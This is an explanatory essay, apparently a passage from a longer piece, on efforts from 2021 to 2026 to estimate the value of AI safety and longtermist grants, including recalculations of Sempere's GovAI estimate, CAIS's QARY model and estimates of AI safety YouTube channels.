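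Sempere was not particularly worried, because he thought anchoring on an accurate summary would do no harm. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who commented on the draft, replied that Sempere would of course think the summary was accurate, since it contained his own opinions. One judge missed the discussion and only read the notes, yet ended up in the same range as the others. That makes pressure during the discussion a less likely explanation for the agreement, but the notes still showed what the others thought. Sempere suggested using a second group without the briefing, which could have shown whether the judges were learning or imitating, but he did not do it.

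Some of the apparent convergence may come from a change of statistic rather than from the discussion. The judges gave means before the discussion and medians afterwards, which Sempere called a methodological accident. Two lognormal estimates with 90% intervals of 1 to 100 and 0.1 to 1,000 have the same median, 10, but their means are about 27 and 500. Judges whose opinions never changed could therefore look much closer together in the second table.

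A reader found errors in that table too. For the AI Fellowship, the combined distribution started at −73, although no individual judge's interval went below −2.4. One judge's interval, 250 to 320, did not include that judge's median of 35.

The participants were not enthusiastic about the method. One found the tree painful to fill in. Another was very surprised by their own combined estimates and became sceptical of pairwise comparisons. They attributed the later agreement to common sense and to people moving points between grants. A third called the results "clearly mediocre" but a good place to start, and wanted far more data on what each grant had produced.

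Sempere estimated that the test took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including his own time, and thought practice might reduce this to one hour. One or two full-time people would be roughly enough to cover the 300 to 1,000 grants he guessed that effective altruist funders made each year. Lifland was more excited about evaluating whole organizations in depth than about producing more shallow estimates.

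### A pathway estimate for GovAI

Sempere also tried to estimate GovAI's effect on existential risk directly, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) before 2030. If someone did, he assumed a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and if so, a 90% chance that the developer would be DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In that case, he supposed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He based this last figure mostly on Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, having become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind.

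These inputs give

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

or 16.2 basis points. Sempere printed 8.1, exactly half, which is the result of multiplying by the initial 50% as well. That step is a mistake, because the rise from 50% to 55% is already a difference between two probabilities.

Sempere then replaced the four numbers with distributions: 1 to 30%, 10 to 50%, 80 to 100%, and a rise of 0.1 to 10 percentage points. After he cut off impossible values, their means are about 0.090, 0.251, 0.890 and 0.026. The distributions are independent, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, about 5.2 basis points. He reported 52 basis points, and a few lines later used 72 to estimate GovAI's value.

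For that, Sempere needed a price for reducing existential risk. Zhang had asked on the EA Forum in November 2021 how much effective altruists should pay to reduce it by one basis point. Zhang's tentative answer was that they should fund work at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was resilient. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding it right away, though he thought research and seed money were justified. Sempere used the two figures as a range. The recalculated column below is not Sempere's.

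| | Sempere's figure | Recalculated from his inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 8.1 basis points | 16.2 basis points |
| Distributions, mean | 52 basis points | 5.2 basis points |
| Basis points used for the price | 72 | 5.2 |
| Value at Zhang's price | $7.2 billion to $72 billion | $520 million to $5.2 billion |

With the corrections, the distributions give a result about a third as high as the single numbers, rather than six times as high. This makes more sense, because Sempere had roughly halved his estimate of GovAI's effect in between. The corrected result is the mean of a wide distribution, with a median of about 1.1 basis points and a 90% interval from roughly 0.06 to 20.

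His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after these calculations. The estimate covers all of GovAI's work, so only part of the effect can be attributed to the Oxford grant. But even if the grant accounted for 1% of the effect, its share would be worth $5.2 million at the lower price, about 12 times its cost. The price itself is uncertain. In September 2022 Zhang described his numbers as off-the-cuff and worried that people would base large decisions on them, although he saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. One commenter had reached $3.5 billion without counting future generations, by valuing one basis point of 7 billion lives at $5,000 each.

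The assumptions are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Lifland found the estimate too optimistic, and trusted it less than most rough calculations because it left out building up the field of AI governance, the main way he expected GovAI to have an impact. Sempere replied that the crucial number was the five-point rise, that Dafoe's position at DeepMind supported it, and that even a handwavy estimate was meaningful. This doesn't answer the point about field-building, which could make the true effect larger than the model's estimate even if the effect through DeepMind is weaker. Sempere also ruled out harm by cutting off the effect at zero, although one of his judges had given the same grant an interval that started at −16.

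Anyone with a calculator can find the misplaced factor of 50%, and Lifland could point out the missing route because the other steps were written out. A judge's score of 71 out of 100 shows no steps to check. Sempere came to prefer pathway estimates for important decisions for much the same reason, and kept relative estimates for quick, lower-level ones. He had previously thought that estimating a final effect, for example in basis points, would take too much work. It may still take too much work for small grants, whose recipients seldom explain how they expect to have an impact as clearly as GovAI did, though he hoped evaluators could reuse templates.

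### Better use of the comparisons

In October the statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, applied a standard regression to the March answers. In his model, each answer is the true ratio of the judge's values multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms gives

log(answer) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

and the regression finds the values that fit all of a judge's answers best. In the earlier example, with routes of 50 and 20, it makes A worth about 27 times C instead of 32. The result is closer to the direct answer because the route through B contains two errors.

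The typical size of the error then measures a judge's inconsistency. Five judges scored between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech scored 2.22, a factor of about nine, even though he had tried to be consistent. Without four of his answers, his score falls to about 0.87. Moss advised judges not to aim for consistency, because working out each answer from earlier ones adds no new information.

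The judges' values scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Moss was impressed. The wide range of documents raised the score, because anyone would rate Shannon's paper far above a forum comment. A donor choosing between two similar grants should expect less agreement. Even after Moss combined all six judges, the 95% interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference paper, and he suspected that the model estimated the uncertainty incorrectly. The model also can't handle harmful projects, because it takes logarithms.

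In 2023, Gooen proposed storing the estimates as relative value functions, short programs that take two items and return a distribution for the ratio of their values. Suppose $1 buys the average person between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and $5 buys between 0.005 and 500. Almost all of the uncertainty is about the value of money, which affects both amounts. A program in Squiggle can define this shared factor once and use it for both, so that $5 comes out as worth 4.7 to 5 times as much as $1. Treating the two ranges as independent would instead give $1 a 37% chance of being worth more than $5.

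An estimator can therefore compare similar projects precisely and still link them to very different ones through a single, much less certain comparison. The drawback is that estimators have to write code and their readers have to learn the format. Ratios can also hide a disagreement about sign. Two people may agree that one clean meat project matters twice as much as another, while one of them thinks both projects are harmful because of their effects on insects. Both people would give a ratio of 2, though one would fund the projects and the other would try to stop them. Gooen thought this ambiguity could sometimes be an advantage, since the two can still share an estimate. For items whose value might be zero or negative, he preferred to store a pair of values rather than one ratio, but that format requires estimators to broadly agree on which items do good and which do harm.

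## Later attempts at the same task, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, longtermist donors still had nothing like GiveWell. Eevee, a forum user, complained in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023) that the existing funds made grants and in effect told donors to trust them. The nearest substitute had been Larks's yearly reviews of AI safety charities, which he gave up after 2021. He called them "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and had never been sure how many people they helped. When Zhang asked whether donors had told him that the reviews were useful or had changed a decision, Larks replied that some had, sometimes years later and generally without figures. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

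Gooen thought there was little demand for evaluation. GiveWell serves many small donors, while a few large funders supplied most longtermist money, and for years they had more money than good projects. He hadn't seen a large funder show much interest in paying for evaluation. People who could do the job well mostly preferred to work at Open Philanthropy or on AI safety itself, and the field was friendly enough that candid criticism was scarce. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to fund an evaluator if he thought the work would be done well.

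A commenter called CEvans doubted that anyone could make such estimates well, because nobody gets feedback on whether a project reduced existential risk. CEvans thought any estimate would contain so many assumptions about the world that it would mislead donors who did not know the field. Jeff Kaufman, who worked on detecting new pandemics early, answered that people can test a project's earlier steps. For example, his group could measure how well it identified known pathogens in sequencing data. CEvans replied that converting this measurement, which Sempere would call the narrow unit, into existential risk would still require a conversion factor based on guesses about how likely a catastrophic pandemic was and how much early detection would help.

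### Estimates that go all the way to extinction

Larsen answered CEvans with two rough sums in "microdooms". A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, so a hundred of them make one basis point. He gave a campaign for a law on the training of frontier AI systems a 4% chance of success, and assumed that the law would cut the risk by one percentage point:

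0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

His other example was a year of research by an average scholar at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He supposed that 3,000 person-years of work had solved 1% of the alignment problem so far, and that a full solution was half of what humanity needed to survive:

0.5 × 0.01 / 3,000 ≈ 1.7 microdooms

At the lower of the two prices Zhang suggested in 2021, $100 million per basis point, a microdoom is worth $1 million. The scholar's year would then be worth $1.7 million and the campaign $400 million.

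Larsen called both estimates terrible. He pointed out that a badly designed law might raise the risk by five points instead of lowering it by one. If the chance of that is more than one in six, the campaign does harm on average. CEvans could not tell whether "half of what humanity needed" meant halving the risk this century or doing half of the work that would bring the risk close to zero. Both agreed that such estimates were better than nothing. Larsen, unlike CEvans, expected ten hours of work on each to narrow the uncertainty a lot.

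Rethink Priorities, a research organization, spent far more than ten hours on the problem. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, from late 2023, compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the DALYs (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) they avert per $1,000. Users can enter their own distributions for the moral weight of animals or the risk of extinction in each future era, much as Sempere had wanted for step 4.

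The software draws 150,000 random samples of the inputs. For a project on existential risk, each sample also determines whether a catastrophe happens and whether the project prevents it, makes no difference or causes it. The results therefore show the range of the project's possible outcomes, not a range for its expected value. Sempere had left this distinction unclear in his 2022 test with AI safety grants.

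When users allow for a long future, the average result for existential risk projects swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and takes billions of samples to stabilize. If the project saves or destroys a galaxy-wide civilization in one sample in a million, 86% of runs with 150,000 samples contain no such case. In most of the other runs, a single case determines the size and sign of the average.

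More samples solve the numerical problem, but the inputs are still hard to choose. The value of preventing extinction depends mostly on how long humanity's successors would survive and how fast they would spread through space, and Rethink Priorities considered both radically uncertain. By default, the model ignores everything after a thousand years. It also treats the inputs as independent, which may be its weakest assumption. If projects are more likely to backfire in scenarios where humanity would expand quickly, their expected value could be hugely negative. Rethink Priorities called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes.

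### Stopping at research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, avoided modeling the far future by using a narrow unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), in its models, also from 2023. One QARY is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool with manipulated inputs). Sempere's influence is easiest to see here, since CAIS thanked QURI for creating Squiggle, and Sempere and Nolan for early help with it.

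*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) begins with a simplified programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working from two years from now until year 60. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something of no relevance to safety:

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million

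The full model makes research worth 20% less for each year of delay, because early researchers have more influence on a young field. Applied to the simple example, this discount shrinks 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.9 years today:

0.8² / −ln(0.8) ≈ 2.9

The discount reduces the result by a factor of 20, from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9. Someone who expects safety research to become more useful as AI systems advance could reasonably leave the discount out.

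CAIS compared four student programmes with directly funding researchers who study trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, an online-era CAIS summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
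| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year, on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years, on trojans | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

A reader wondered how one year of a scientist's work could count as 84 years. CAIS had assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as average and that the topic was ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, then applied small discounts. With a scientist of average ability, the estimate drops from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17, slightly below the estimate for CAIS's discontinued summer course.

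The relevance weights matter most. CAIS set them according to its own view of which research was useful, and acknowledged that two plausible views could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand. Most other inputs were quick first guesses, and the Atlas Fellowship's organizers were too busy to comment on theirs. The ranking of the student programmes is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the programmes all aim to produce researchers at about the same time and the discount affects them similarly. The exception is the student group, which includes PhD students and ranks first if research is very urgent but ties for last otherwise. One reader asked whether the results had changed which programmes CAIS ran.

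### Minutes of attention

In *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (May 2025), Nottingham asked whether Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. She spent about 20 hours on the question, too little to evaluate more than 50 organizations. She picked out 13 nonprofits whose work might make superintelligent AI safer, and found six that were publicly seeking donations. She gave no cost-effectiveness figure for any of them and was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six. Donors also worried that projects the large funders had turned down might not be worth funding, and those funders published little of their reasoning. A commenter suggested Sempere's review of 12 organizations, which was four years old by then.

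In September 2025, Trazzi's *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* was still looking for estimates such as how much $10 million to an organization would reduce extinction risk. The advisory group Longview Philanthropy said in a reply that it used private estimates to advise donors who gave over $100,000 a year to AI safety.

A week later, Manifund published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, in which Abramovitch and Austin (2025) multiplied the minutes people had spent watching each channel by three weights. The first is for the audience, with a random person worldwide counting as 1. The second is for how well a video gets its message across, with an average Robert Miles video counting as 1. The third runs from −1 to 1 according to how far the evaluator agrees with the message. They then divided by the cost, including the creators' unpaid time, and got around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted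 minutes per dollar for good channels. For comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the average global income to watch for ten minutes.

Data from Miles, whose videos Sempere had valued at 4 cents a view in 2021, showed how much these figures could change. Marcus Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing at a cost of $1 million, and gave Miles a total weight of 12. Miles replied that people had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes. He estimated another 97.3 million for his videos on Computerphile, a separate channel about computing, and put his total grants at about $300,000.

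| Inputs for Robert Miles | Minutes per dollar | With a weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's minutes and cost | 32 | 380 |
| Miles's minutes, Abramovitch's cost | 144 | 1,720 |
| Miles's minutes, grants only | 479 | 5,750 |

The middle row is probably the fairest of the three. Austin Chen of Manifund explained that the $1 million was meant to include years when Miles had supported himself. If an evaluator ignored unpaid work, a channel would look cheap until its creator asked for a salary. The middle row still leaves out whatever Computerphile spent on its videos.

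The weights caused more argument. Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, had received a weight of 0.2 for his YouTube channel, a sixtieth of the weight for Miles, although one of his most watched videos was an interview with Miles. Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7. He also said that correcting the viewing time and cost of his TikTok clips would raise them from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch stood by his cost figure, which included weeks that Trazzi had worked before receiving his grant.

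Kaufman questioned using minutes watched as the unit. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, but the second scores higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. When Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 and Miles's channel had only 7. Abramovitch thought that one-minute videos seldom lead people to act, and that donors really want to pay for career changes, protests or letters to the government.

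Minutes are a poor measure of those too. Trazzi later cited a video with at most 80,000 views that led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians, because its creator spent the whole video asking for them. He believed that a collaboration with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mostly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people rather than only counting readers. It found that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing its material, and that the change lasted. Nobody has shown how much an email or a changed mind reduces the risk.

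Mox, which hosts AI safety programmes, cited the video estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar when it argued for spending money on a three-month fellowship for twenty video creators. Manifund has since listed an eight-week programme for eight creators, developed at Mox. It is unclear whether the estimate changed anyone's mind, because Austin and Abramovitch had already mentioned a possible creator fellowship when they introduced the figures. The estimate is also an average for channels that people already knew about, whereas a fellowship pays for beginners, many of whom may never find an audience.

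### What would have happened anyway

All of these estimates depend on what would have happened without the project. CAIS, for instance, had to guess how many students would have become safety researchers without its programmes. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for evidence on this from 17 programmes, in a field that had received at least $70 million. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one published a full cost per outcome.

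MATS was among the most open. In its alumni survey, which 46% answered, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might have entered the field anyway. A job placement also adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

Laura Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap test. The programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they could compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be about equally able. If more of the admitted applicants are working on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. Evaluators could find most outcomes on LinkedIn.

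The main difficulty is small sample size. Suppose half of the near-misses end up in AI safety, and a programme raises this to 65%. With 60 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 32 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real effect. With 600 in each group, the interval narrows to about 9 to 21 points. Thomas-Walters therefore wanted the programmes to pool their data.

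Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated its impact in detail without publishing the results. He would have liked to see a GiveWell for AI safety, but thought it would need experts in AI safety strategy, whom even the grantmakers struggled to hire. He also resisted a randomized trial, because mentors volunteer their time and want the best applicants. Thomas-Walters's test avoids this problem by using decisions the programmes have already made. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, a training programme, raised a better objection, which was that most of the value may come from the best three participants in a cohort, and a comparison at the cutoff would not measure the effect on them. In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, which gave a full cost per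 outcome but had no comparison group.

### AI assistance and Sempere's later verdict

By 2026 evaluators were using AI systems for some of this work. Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the original page. Miles had used an AI research tool to add up his grants, and Claude to adapt Abramovitch's script so that it counted the Computerphile videos. Such tools could make reviews like those of Larks much less laborious and catch errors like the missing videos. But both people and AI systems still have to judge how much more relevant one research topic is than another without an observed outcome to check against.

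*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), which its author drafted with help from Claude Opus 4.6, estimates that an additional early-career researcher is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year to GiveWell's charities. That is close to the $1.7 million that follows from Larsen's and Zhang's figures. The agreement is weak evidence because both results come from guesses about how much one researcher can reduce the risk. The author endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply, and recommends that readers put their own numbers into its calculator.

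In the 2023 discussion, Sempere largely agreed with Gooen's explanation, but added that not investing more in longtermist evaluation seven years earlier had been a mistake. Asked in *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* why he had chosen seven years, he answered that it seemed like enough time to have produced something good. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which was developing methods for evaluating climate and nuclear projects, conceded that the organization's work might take that long to become good. On that timescale, the efforts that began in 2023 would mature around 2030.
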